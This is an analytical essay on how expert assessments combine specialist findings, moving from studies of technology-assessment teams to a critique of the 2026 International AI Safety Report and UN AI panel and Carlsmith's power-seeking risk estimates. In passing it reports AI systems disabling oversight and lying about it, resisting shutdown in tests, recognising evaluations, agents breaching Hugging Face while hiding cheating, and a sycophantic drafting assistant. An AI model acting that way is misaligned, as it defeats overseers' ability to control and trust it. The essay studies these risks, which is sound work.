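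The researchers interviewed more than 50 participants. They formed hypotheses from interviews about the first 12 projects, then asked more precise questions about the other 12. They kept only results that looked similar in the second group and in all 24 together. This was a reasonable precaution, but the published figures still include the projects that suggested the hypotheses.

Two members of the research team, who had not interviewed the participants, scored each report from 1 to 5 for integration. Reports scored high if their analyses depended on one another, for instance if the economist's calculations used the environmental findings, and low if the analyses merely appeared side by side. The two readers' scores had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, and the team then reconciled the differences.

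These scores measure how well the parts of a report fit together. In an assessment with a fixed question, integration also means answering the sponsor's question, and a report could get a 5 without doing that.

### Four ways to combine the work

Rossini and colleagues identified four procedures for combining the experts' work. Most teams mixed them, and very few chose one deliberately. The dam example shows what a team would have to do under each.

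In common group learning, each expert drafts a chapter and the whole group criticises it. Someone else, often from another field, then rewrites it. For example, a lawyer might rewrite an engineer's chapter on repairs. The group repeats this until everyone understands the whole report. However, the report loses depth because it can use only ideas that every member has mastered.

In modelling, the team enters its findings into a shared model, which shows how a change in one figure affects the others. This works well when the subject is narrow and the data are compatible. Such a model would probably leave out the fishing club's attachment to the reservoir unless someone assigned it a price.

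In negotiation among experts, each specialist remains responsible for their own chapter. The experts discuss the points where their subjects overlap, often in pairs, and then revise their own analyses. On one project, a lawyer told an economist that his analysis ignored the institutions involved, and the economist redid it. This approach preserves depth, but experts must let outsiders interfere with their work, which goes against their training. None of the 24 projects relied mainly on negotiation.

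The last procedure is integration by a leader, who talks to each expert separately and combines the results alone. The integrator in the dam example worked roughly this way, which was manageable with only three chapters. Rossini and colleagues thought it inadequate for a large study, because one person can't master so much specialised material. A leader who doesn't understand the material well may also be reluctant to challenge the experts, and may just tidy their prose instead.

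The researchers recommended common group learning for describing the technology and its setting, and negotiation for working out its effects. This advice is plausible, but it comes from interviews and their judgement. They suggested comparing the procedures properly by having three teams assess the same technology, each using a different one.

### What went with better integration

The researchers had firmer evidence about how teams were led and organised. They could not classify every project, so the numbers below do not always add up to 24. The averages for team size combine several of their categories.

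| Feature of the project | Projects | Average integration score |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic leader | 10 | 3.27 |
| Authoritarian leader | 7 | 2.14 |
| Hands-off leader | 3 | 1.93 |
| In the final phase, all core members talked to one another | 4 | 3.80 |
| In the final phase, a mixed pattern | 8 | 3.25 |
| In the final phase, members mostly talked to the leader | 9 | 1.92 |
| Core team of one or two | 3 | 1.33 |
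| Core team of three to five | 14 | 2.97 |
| Core team of six or eight | 6 | 2.75 |

Among comparisons with more than a handful of projects on each side, the largest gap is in communication during the final phase. But a shortage of time could explain both why members stopped talking to one another and why the report was fragmented. In several projects, rigid budgets left too little time for parts of the work, and the principal investigator had to finish the report almost alone.

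Rossini and colleagues recommended a core team of three to five. Their figures are good evidence against teams of one or two, although only three teams were that small. Larger teams scored almost as well as those of the recommended size, so the evidence against them is weak. The only team of eight, which had made a deliberate effort to overcome the problems of its size, had the highest average score in the comparison, 4.50.

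Teams that redid the whole assessment more often also produced better-integrated reports, with a correlation of 0.50. The researchers suggested about three rounds: a quick one to settle the scope, one for the main analysis, and one to connect the parts. The staff of Global 2000 had no round for connecting the parts, so the food specialists never used the findings about deteriorating farmland.

Teams from very different disciplines did better, although the researchers had expected them to struggle. People from obviously different fields may realise early that they will have to work at understanding each other. Another unexpected result was that the three projects led by social scientists or economists averaged 4.00, while those led by people with broad or "systems" backgrounds averaged 2.32. Three projects are too few to say much about who should lead.

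The researchers also expected better-integrated reports to be shallower or narrower, but integration, depth and breadth rose together. However, the same two readers gave all three scores, so a reader who was impressed by a report might have scored it higher on all three.

The researchers drew a causal diagram in which six features, including leadership and repetition, accounted for about half of the variation in integration. They built these features from about 21 measurements and adjusted the diagram as they went. With only 24 projects, that much flexibility makes it easy to find a diagram that fits well, and the researchers acknowledged that others could fit the data too.

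### Teams in the laboratory

The same researchers ran some small experiments, which *Experimental Technology Assessment* (Chubin, Rossini and colleagues, 1979) also describes. Two groups of five met for three sessions of about four hours. Each group had a physicist, an economist, another social scientist and two systems specialists. They assessed solar energy, a waste disposal system and the four-day week, and the organisers told them whether to use common learning, modelling or negotiation.

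Both groups preferred common learning and played down individual expertise. When told to build a model, they sketched boxes and arrows, then went back to common learning. One group resisted negotiation even after the organisers intervened. The exercise may have encouraged these preferences, because the participants did not consider themselves experts on the topics and four hours left little time for specialised analysis.

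People contributed fewer ideas while leading a session, then became more active again once someone else took over. An assessment that makes its most original thinker the chair may therefore lose some of that person's ideas.

In every session the members talked freely until time ran short. They then divided up the writing and gave their sections to the leader, who arranged them and often added an introduction and conclusion. According to Rossini and colleagues, the results looked more like collections of fragments than integrated reports. The organisers could see time pressure change how people communicated in these sessions, which makes it more likely that the same thing happened in the 24 real projects.

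A third group, made up of a chemist, an engineer, an economist and a political scientist, all professors, ranked ten disciplines by "intellectual stature". They put physics, chemistry and mathematics at the top, and anthropology, political science, psychology and psychiatry at the bottom. The economist objected to equating stature with numbers. The chemist and the engineer were senior to the other two, so seniority as well as discipline may have influenced the ranking.

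Ranking disciplines for two hours is very different from writing a report together, but the interviews also showed signs of a hierarchy among disciplines. One principal investigator called the assessment of social effects "dreaming". A team with this attitude might trust a weak calculation over a well-supported finding that nobody can put into numbers.

### What audiences and reviewers look for

Rossini and colleagues studied what teams produced. The Global Environmental Assessment project, whose results Mitchell, Clark, Cash and Dickson published in 2006, studied how assessments affected the people they were meant to inform. Its cases included sea-level rise in Maine and Hawaii, and biosafety.

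Clark and colleagues argue that an assessment's influence depends on its salience, credibility and legitimacy. An assessment is salient if it seems relevant to the audience's decisions, credible if its technical content seems sound, and legitimate if the process seems fair. Audiences can judge the same report differently.

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, by Cash, Clark and colleagues, examines how salience, credibility and legitimacy can support or undermine one another. If a town commissioning a report on a dam asked the local fishing club which questions the report should cover, the club would probably find it more relevant and fairer. If the club helped to write the engineering chapter, its members might trust the process more, but engineers might trust the findings less.

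Salience, credibility and legitimacy are all perceptions, so an assessment can have them without being integrated. The chair's two-page summary recommends what to do with the dam, cites a real engineer and comes from a man who has known the reservoir since childhood. Councillors who never compared it with the chapters might think it has all three qualities, even though it leaves out the fish pass.

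The National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007) uses the same three qualities to compare eight assessments, including those of the IPCC and the ozone panels. It lists eleven "essential elements", such as a clear mandate, strong leadership, a realistic treatment of uncertainty and careful design of interdisciplinary work. Perhaps the most common weakness it found was a mandate too large for the budget.

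According to the National Research Council, the US National Assessment of Climate Change Impacts was funded out of existing agency budgets, and the money reached some regional and sector teams late. The teams' reports were uneven as a result, which made it harder to write a coherent synthesis. A late start also left the authors assessing impacts without some of the climate information they needed.

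An account like this is more useful than the list of elements, because readers can see how one problem led to another. The list is hard to test because eight cases are too few to separate the effects of eleven elements. The National Research Council also judged that none of the cases was a failure, so comparing them can't show which elements prevent failure.

### Do teams lean towards caution?

Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues (2019), in *Discerning Experts*, studied assessments of acid rain, ozone depletion and sea-level rise to see how scientists reached their judgements and how the organisation of the work affected them. In a 2019 Guardian article about the book, *The real reason some scientists downplay the risks of climate change*, they argue that climate scientists are often too conservative, although opponents accuse the scientists of exaggerating.

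Some critics of the IPCC also blame the search for agreement, which can have this effect without anyone intending it. Suppose nine of ten specialists expect the sea to rise by 20 to 60 cm and one thinks 200 cm is possible. All ten might accept that a rise of 20 to 60 cm is possible, but only one accepts the higher figure. A team that prints only what everyone accepts will leave out the 200 cm figure, and a town planning a sea wall will not know that any specialist took it seriously. Recording the dissent and the reasons for it would avoid this.

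But the same rule would remove an unusually low estimate. If teams lean in one direction, something else must be causing it, such as fear of looking alarmist.

It is hard to say how common this is, because assessments on three subjects are a small sample. The National Research Council alone produces more than 200 assessment reports a year, according to NPR for the Cape, Coast & Islands' *Experts Assessing Experts* (2019). Oreskes and Oppenheimer had also criticised particular climate assessments before the book appeared. Among those Oreskes criticised was *Changing Climate*. Its mild forecasts were closer to the 2007 consensus than a more alarming rival's, though that consensus may itself have been too cautious.

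### Language models as drafting assistants

*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 13 climate scientists used an assistant based on Google's Gemini language model to assess the stability of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries heat across the ocean. The assistant drafted an outline, which the scientists revised, and then drafted the sections, which they rewrote. It collated the rewritten sections into a single report, and four of the scientists made the final revisions.

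The scientists spent a total of about 46 hours on the report and estimated that similar work would normally take 100 to 200 hours or more, which suggests they worked two to four times as fast. But four of the 13 estimated a speedup of more than ten times, which would imply at least 465 hours without the assistant. The size of the saving is uncertain because the recorded time leaves out work done outside the program and nobody wrote the same report without the assistant.

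Buck and colleagues found a counterpart in the final report for 123 of the draft's 131 sentences, or 94 per cent. But they counted a sentence as retained if its theme survived. In one example, the scientists changed a recommendation to refine statistical warning signs of a collapse into a recommendation to move beyond purely statistical signs. They also added 168 sentences that had no counterpart in the draft, more than half of the final report's 288.

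The scientists' most important corrections concerned how much researchers agree and how sure they are. The draft claimed a "full scientific consensus" that the circulation was weakening, which the scientists contradicted. They also lowered from medium to low the confidence that humans had caused any weakening, and added evidence that the circulation had been more stable than the draft implied. The assistant had presented conflicting results as a single consistent story. This is a serious fault in a synthesis because readers can't tell that the results conflicted.

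Eight of the 13 scientists noticed the assistant agreeing too readily with its users, and none trusted it fully. An assistant that yields to pressure from users would be a poor judge of a disagreement between two chapters. Four scientists believed the first draft had narrowed the scientists' thinking, three believed it had not, and six were neutral.

The 13 scientists wrote the paper with Google DeepMind staff, so they were evaluating work they had done with a tool their co-authors had built. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. But Buck and colleagues measured how much text survived and how long it took to write, and neither measure shows whether the report's conclusions depended on its evidence. To test that, researchers could give the same papers to several groups, some with an assistant and some without, and ask outside experts to trace each report's conclusions to its sources.

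## How do the current international assessments of AI reach their conclusions?

Governments also commission assessments of AI, and two large international ones appeared in 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* in February. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly created, released a preliminary report in July. Both groups warn that people might lose control of advanced AI systems, but they word the warning differently, and one supports it much better.

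### Who writes the reports

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the report, according to a UK government notice on its procedures, also titled *International AI Safety Report* (2024). An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Each section of the second edition includes a note on what has changed since the first.

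Bengio leads a writing team of more than 30 people, and more than 100 experts contributed in all. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers decide how to use it. The companies that reviewed the draft included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose systems the report assesses.

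This report has a clear integrator, because Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for it, although a disclaimer states that it doesn't necessarily represent his views or those of any other contributor. Under the UK government's notice, the writers should explain where and why experts disagree. They should also work towards a consensus among themselves, but the report can record any dissent that remains.

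The UN panel has no single integrator. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the call for members drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. The panel wrote its report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. It left wider consultation with outside experts until after the report was written.

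The panel as a whole is responsible for the text. According to its disclaimer, there is "a broad consensus among its members", but no member "is expected to endorse every single point". Their agreement is "broad, but not unilateral", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

Suppose the report contained 40 claims and each of 40 members rejected a different one. Every claim would have 39 supporters, but nobody would endorse the whole report. That might not matter if the disputed claims were minor, but readers couldn't tell a claim with 25 supporters from one with 39, because the panel doesn't record who disagreed with what.

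Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but they do not do this for either AI report. Bengio's writing team had full discretion over its text, and the United Nations says that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

### Loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*

In their executive summary, Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". They write that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but are improving in relevant areas. The summary has no references, but readers can easily trace the claim to the report's section on loss of control, which has the same name.

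The section supports this conclusion fairly well. A system that escaped control would need to evade oversight, carry out long plans and resist attempts to shut it down, perhaps by copying itself to other computers. In one laboratory study, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. But AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision, still failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. Models also could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers.

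The word "current" is less well supported, because the report uses evidence published before December 2025, and some of it concerns older models. For example, a chart of skills relevant to self-replication shows results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but the report's table of example systems lists their successors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

According to the report, experts also disagree about which capabilities, at what level, would be enough for loss of control. Without a known threshold, saying that today's systems fall below it requires some judgement. The judgement was reasonable, since the systems failed at basic steps, but the summary presents it as fact. According to the summary, tests may also miss dangerous capabilities because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. It might have been more accurate to write that current systems have not shown the capabilities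 needed for loss of control.

The claim is slightly narrower in the section than in the summary. The section counts only cases where regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible", which is stricter than having no clear path. It also excludes cases where people gradually give up control by relying on AI too much, though some of that is covered elsewhere. The summary doesn't mention this exclusion.

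The summary's entry mentions neither human extinction nor the experts' disagreement about whether it is plausible. In the section, the writers report that some experts find extinction plausible. Others think such catastrophes implausible, either because they believe AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. The writers cite six works for the first view and four for the second.

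The summary's entry on jobs explains that economists disagree and outlines both positions, so the writers had no general policy of leaving disagreements out. But a minister who read only the entry on loss of control would learn that current systems can't cause it, and not that some experts think it could kill everyone while others consider the idea far-fetched.

### Loss of control in the UN panel's report

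The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI makes a different claim in its executive summary: "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." It gives no reference there, and no section of the report is devoted to loss of control. A reader who searches the rest of the report will find three more versions of the claim:

| Part of the report | What the panel writes | Source given for it |
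|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | Reliable methods for retaining control "are lacking" | None |
| Finding on AI agents | Current oversight can't adequately manage the risk of losing control | None |
| Section on security | Keeping agents controllable is an unsolved problem | None |
| Section on governance | Reliable methods for retaining control "remain underdeveloped" | A paper from 2015 |

The governance section's version is almost identical to the summary's, but a little weaker. "Underdeveloped" methods exist and need more work, whereas "lacking" suggests there are none.

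The source is *Corrigibility*, a theoretical paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about designing agents that would let people correct them or switch them off. It dates from 2015, so it can't show what methods were available in 2026. The claim may still be true. Bengio and colleagues cite much newer work on controlling AI systems that may have harmful goals, and they describe the field as "nascent". The panel cites their report several times for other claims, so it had better support available.

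The summary gives a related claim more careful wording, stating that AI systems have violated safety instructions "in laboratory settings" to avoid being shut down. The matching passage in the body omits the laboratory setting and refers to models "lying and cheating". Its source is a 2024 survey of AI deception, which can't include later experiments.

At the launch, Bengio went further than the summary. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes him as warning that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This is hard to dispute, but science can't give that guarantee for many technologies, and a government can't infer from its absence how likely the harm is.

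The UN panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus, but it reports no disagreement about loss of control in either the summary or the body. It gives seven examples of areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs and biological weapons but not loss of control. Yet in September Bengio said that experts still disagree about what can be extrapolated from the evidence on AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*.

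The panel also has little evidence for its claim that AI developers "are reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code", which it says could speed up progress and make loss of control more likely. The only source is a post by Google's chief executive, so the figure probably describes Google alone.

The summary also garbles a statistic about jobs. The economics section reports that roughly 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The summary gives the figure as "over 60%" of jobs, changes the starting date to 1945 and omits that the figure is for the United States. Nothing important depends on these changes, but an outside reviewer who compared the two passages would probably have noticed them.

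### What the three questions and seven domains leave uncombined

Bengio and colleagues organise their report around three questions: what general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task) can do now and might do later, what emerging risks it poses, and what approaches exist for managing those risks and how well they work. Accurate lists are enough to answer the first two. The chapter on risks covers eight risks, from scams to loss of control, without ranking them. World leaders had asked for evidence to inform critical decisions but hadn't said which ones. Hoover's request to his committee on social trends was similarly open-ended.

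Most decisions would need findings from all three chapters. Suppose a government wants to know whether AI agents should help run its electricity grid in 2030. It has to consider how capable the agents will be by then, whether they might pursue goals their operators never gave them, and whether safeguards would work on agents that capable. The chapter on capabilities includes four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ranging from stagnation to acceleration. The section on loss of control refers to that chapter but doesn't cover how the risk would differ between the scenarios.

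Saying this would not have required recommending a policy. If progress stalled, for example, today's safeguards might keep working on the agents they were designed for. If it accelerated, the grid's operators might have to rely on safeguards that nobody had tested on such capable agents. These answers would be conditional, much like the IPCC's findings about different emissions paths.

The report combines findings from different chapters in places. In its account, loss of control requires an AI system to have enough capability, a tendency to use it harmfully and an environment that gives it the opportunity. Readers can use these three conditions to see which findings from other chapters matter. The report also connects the finding that models recognise tests with how companies manage risk. Companies use tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, so those decisions become less reliable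 if models behave differently during tests.

The UN panel has the still broader task of assessing the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI. It presents eight general findings and seven sections on particular domains, such as economics, security and human rights. The finding on AI agents comes closest to a synthesis because it brings together loss of control, cyberattacks, propaganda and scientific research. Other findings mostly repeat material from one domain. For instance, the panel reports in both the finding on shared reality and the section on democracy that adjusting a model after its initial training can make it up to 51 per cent more persuasive.

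The panel comes close to a useful conclusion, but reaching it requires combining findings from two sections. In the section on health, education and agriculture, the panel reports measurable gains from task-specific AI, such as systems that screen for a single disease. In the section on security, it is particularly worried about AI agents. A government could infer that it can pursue many of the documented benefits without taking on much of the risk of losing control of AI. It would still face a harder choice about programming and office work, where general-purpose systems provide much of the benefit. The panel notes that task-specific tools are sometimes "safer and easier to assess", but it never compares their benefits with the risks of agents.

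The General Assembly also limited the panel to non-military uses of AI, so even a perfect synthesis would leave out autonomous weapons and could only partly answer questions about human control.

### How much changes between editions

In its summary, the UN panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, has been doubling every four to seven months. Doubling every seven months multiplies the length by about 3.3 in a year, and doubling every four months multiplies it by eight. If leading systems can complete one-hour tasks when one annual edition appears, they may therefore be able to complete tasks of three to eight hours by the next.

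According to the page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report is scheduled for a UN meeting in May 2027, ten months after the first. Bengio and colleagues stopped collecting evidence before December 2025. If their next edition came out in February 2027, readers would by then be relying on evidence at least 14 months old.

| Time elapsed | Growth if length doubles every 7 months | Growth if length doubles every 4 months |
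|---|---|---|
| 10 months (July 2026 to May 2027) | 2.7 times | 5.7 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 14 months (December 2025 to February 2027) | 4 times | 11.3 times |

Bengio and colleagues report a change of a similar size between their first two editions. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up at least threefold from under ten minutes a year earlier.

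The trend may not continue, and a system that can work through a programming task eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous. But at the current rate, the statement that AI agents can't yet operate alone for long periods could be out of date before the next edition, while the statement that experts disagree about extinction probably won't be. The conclusion that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control depends partly on the statement about agents, so it may not last either.

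Careful checking therefore leaves a report more out of date. During two extra months of review, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow by another 22 to 41 per cent. The UN panel's report, prepared in three months, was more up to date than one that took a year, but it contained mistakes that a longer review might have caught.

### The first thematic brief

The panel can respond faster by publishing thematic briefs between its annual reports. It released the first on 21 September 2026, after OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents had, during an internal test, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

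The brief was narrower than the July report and covered what this incident showed about human control. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel separated what had happened from what might happen with more capable agents. Bengio said that three conditions had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. He and his colleagues had set out the same conditions in February, so the panel could apply an existing framework to an actual case.

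dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that the agents got around the test's safeguards, coordinated through a software tool not designed for that purpose, and hid their attempts to cheat. Some "sacrificed" themselves for the group. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's explanation of why this differs from an ordinary malfunction. Making a system more competent usually helps if it makes random mistakes, but can make matters worse if it is pursuing the wrong goal, because it will pursue that goal more effectively.

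The panel concluded that stopping the incident was "no assurance that humans can reliably keep AI agents under control today". By contrast, Bengio and colleagues had judged in February that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The incident accounts for some of the change, but the two groups also define loss of control differently. In the brief, it means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, while in the February report it means that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

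Suppose an agent escapes from a test on Friday and ignores its operators until they shut it down on Monday. It was out of control for the weekend under the brief's definition, but never under the February definition. A government comparing the two documents could easily conclude that the danger had grown faster than it had.

Some members of the panel were wary of how people talk about these risks. At an event in New York on the day of the release, Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive who sits on the panel, was asked about recent warnings that AI could kill everyone. She replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", The Straits Times reported. In its own press release that day, the panel said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Also that day, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control.

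### Criticisms and replies

A week after the July report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, asked how readers could know the panel was independent of governments and industry. They thought it unclear whether governments could filter its findings. The rule against UN review or approval addresses this fairly directly, and the United Nations also says the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work.

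The drawback of not requiring government approval is that no government has agreed to the findings. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes two demands that such bodies must balance. Governments want assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence for their assessments to be credible. The article's author, Tony Oweke, previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a group of 134 developing countries.

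The reply on financial interests is weaker. Members must disclose any interest that could create a conflict, but the report doesn't print what they disclosed. It names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues say this isn't evidence of improper influence, but they want readers to be able to check. Their own article is more open, disclosing that Dignum served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel and that the site publishing the article has received money from the Omidyar Network.

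The *International AI Safety Report* raises similar questions because its sponsor's own institute, the UK's AI Security Institute, supplied both staff and evidence. The report's secretariat comes from that institute and from Mila, a research institute that Bengio founded. The AI Security Institute also produced the results in the chart on self-replication. There is no sign that this distorted the report.

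Tucker and colleagues also object that the UN panel warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems but then relies on them itself. The claim about 75 per cent of new code is a good example. The figure for the length of software tasks is a weaker example, because it comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models but doesn't sell them.

They also argue that the panel put frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the harms that existing systems already cause, without explaining why. This seems to overstate the report's emphasis. Only two of the eight findings are mainly about how advanced systems outpace measurement and oversight, while others deal with inequality between countries, disinformation and human rights. The criticism fits the panel's publicity better, since its web page describes the report's "central warning" as the failure of current safeguards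 to keep pace with AI.

Their objection to the panel's "smoothed broad consensus" is stronger. Readers of the July report can't tell whether the panel dropped any findings in its search for agreement. If it did, that didn't make the claim about control any milder, because the panel's wording is more alarming than that of Bengio and colleagues. Readers can see, however, that the panel left out a disagreement that its co-chair later acknowledged.

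The two reports have also raised the question of duplication. The United Nations replies that the panel is a permanent scientific body with members from every region, unlike one-off or temporary efforts. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their second edition to emerging risks, partly to complement the panel's work, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Both reports still cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, jobs and loss of control.

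The two groups overlap, which weakens the case for duplicating work to give governments two independent judgements on the same question. Bengio leads one group and co-chairs the other. Two more members of the panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers on the *International AI Safety Report*, and the panel cites that report when discussing risks from AI systems whose behaviour diverges from human goals. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had reached it.

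## How should an assessment of advanced AI risk be designed?

Neither of the two international AI reports is meant to answer one specific question about loss of control, so a government that needs such an answer would have to commission it separately. Researchers have published several designs for AI assessments, but these deal mostly with who should write the reports and how much say governments should have, and less with how to combine separate chapters into an answer.

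### What researchers have proposed

In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) recommend two separate assessments because they doubt that one process can be fast, rigorous, broad and acceptable to every government. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, with governments closely involved, as they are at the IPCC. Independent academics would write a narrower report on advanced AI at least once a year. Governments might endorse the questions for this second report, but they would not edit what the academics wrote in response. The two groups could share advisers and evidence, but neither would have to wait for the other before publishing.

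The UN instead chose a panel run by scientists, whose findings no government approves. Pouget and colleagues had advised against a similar arrangement because they feared that a purely scientific process at the UN would dilute the material on AI risks and still fail to win governments' support. So far the fear about dilution looks misplaced, because the panel's July report was more alarming about human control than the *International AI Safety Report*. It is too early to judge whether governments will support the panel.

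*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposes putting the scientists and the governments into one institution. Four working groups would cover AI's capabilities and risks, its impacts, access to it, and its use for sustainable development. Each would publish a report and then an update six months later. A committee of 15 to 20 independent experts would combine these into an annual report, and Morse and colleagues suggest that generalists on the committee draft it. They want to define that job before anyone is appointed, since the experts would all have full-time work elsewhere. This proposal provides for an integrator more clearly than the others discussed here.

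It also has a weakness that the IPCC avoids. A council of 40 countries could change the annual report's wording by a two-thirds vote, so 27 governments could overrule the scientists, whereas IPCC authors can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters. But no single government could block a sentence, and any government that lost a vote could add a dissenting footnote.

Many researchers produce evidence about AI, and Bengio's team synthesises it. Before the UN formed its panel, Bommasani (2025) argued in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that no established body helped scientists work out what they could agree on. He would give this task to NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, starting with a standing working group, public debates, and surveys of researchers before and after the conference. He suggests taking technical questions first, such as which tests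 of AI models policymakers should trust.

The surveys could help an assessment by showing what researchers thought before they influenced one another. Consensus is less necessary, since a report can answer its question and record who disagrees. Bommasani concedes that the IPCC may play down extreme outcomes when it seeks agreement, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. NeurIPS also relies heavily on AI companies for funding, and a conference of AI researchers can't settle questions of law or economics.

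Velasco and colleagues, writing in December 2025, approve of the UN's choice of an independent panel. They want assessments to draw more on social science and on knowledge held by companies, but to leave regulation to others. One of them heads AI policy at the UN office for digital technologies, so their approval isn't entirely disinterested. Their example of an international assessment of agriculture should worry any designer. More than 400 experts worked on it between 2005 and 2008, and several major countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, rejected the result.

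### By discipline or by argument

All these proposals would organise the work by subject. A sponsor could instead list the steps of an argument and ask for a chapter on each. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) shows what this might look like, although Carlsmith wrote the whole report himself. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI risk research, but says in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that the views are his own.

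Carlsmith asks whether advanced AI systems will, by 2070, cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He considers systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. He breaks the question into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

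Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report and give their own figures. The table includes figures from two of these reviewers, the philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team. It also includes the combined forecast of a group of "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

| Premise, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith, 2021 | Wallace | Engineer | Superforecasters, 2023 |
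|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 30% | 80% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 10% | 25% |
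| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 75% | 90% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | No figure | 70% | 40% |
| Overall | About 5% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

Carlsmith's overall figure is the product of his six probabilities: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.05. Anyone who disagrees with one of them can substitute another number. For example, a reader who is now certain that such systems will become possible can divide the overall figure by 0.65 and get about 8 per cent.

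A revised total is much less useful without revised figures for the premises behind it. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. His note announcing the change gives no new probabilities for the premises. Certainty about the first premise would have raised their product only to 8 per cent, so he had probably changed his mind about a later premise too, but readers can't tell which.

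### What the reviews revealed

Aschenbrenner (2021), *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked reviewers to read the report and email their answers to Open Philanthropy, which planned to share them with Carlsmith. Twelve reviewers allowed publication, and half of those put the risk at 2 per cent or less. The philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.00002 per cent, or one in five million, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave more than 77 per cent.

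A survey that asked only for the overall figure would have shown Wallace and the engineer agreeing on 2 per cent, though they reached it for different reasons. Wallace doubted that such systems would be possible by 2070, but thought serious damage very likely if they were possible, there were strong incentives to build them, and safe versions were much harder to make. The engineer expected the systems to be possible by then, but thought serious damage unlikely even under those conditions.

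Combining their answers premise by premise would also have produced a strange result. On the five premises that both answered, Wallace's figures multiply to 1.7 per cent and the engineer's to 3.2 per cent, but averaging the two answers to each premise and then multiplying gives 7.7 per cent. The same thing happened with the engineer and the lawyer who estimated the chances of repairing the dam and renewing its licence.

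The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much more optimistic about the rest. They thought it quite likely that developers would find safe systems much harder to build, but unlikely that the resulting failures would grow into a catastrophe. This suggests that a sponsor needs a strong chapter on how governments and companies respond to early accidents, as well as one on how AI systems acquire their goals.

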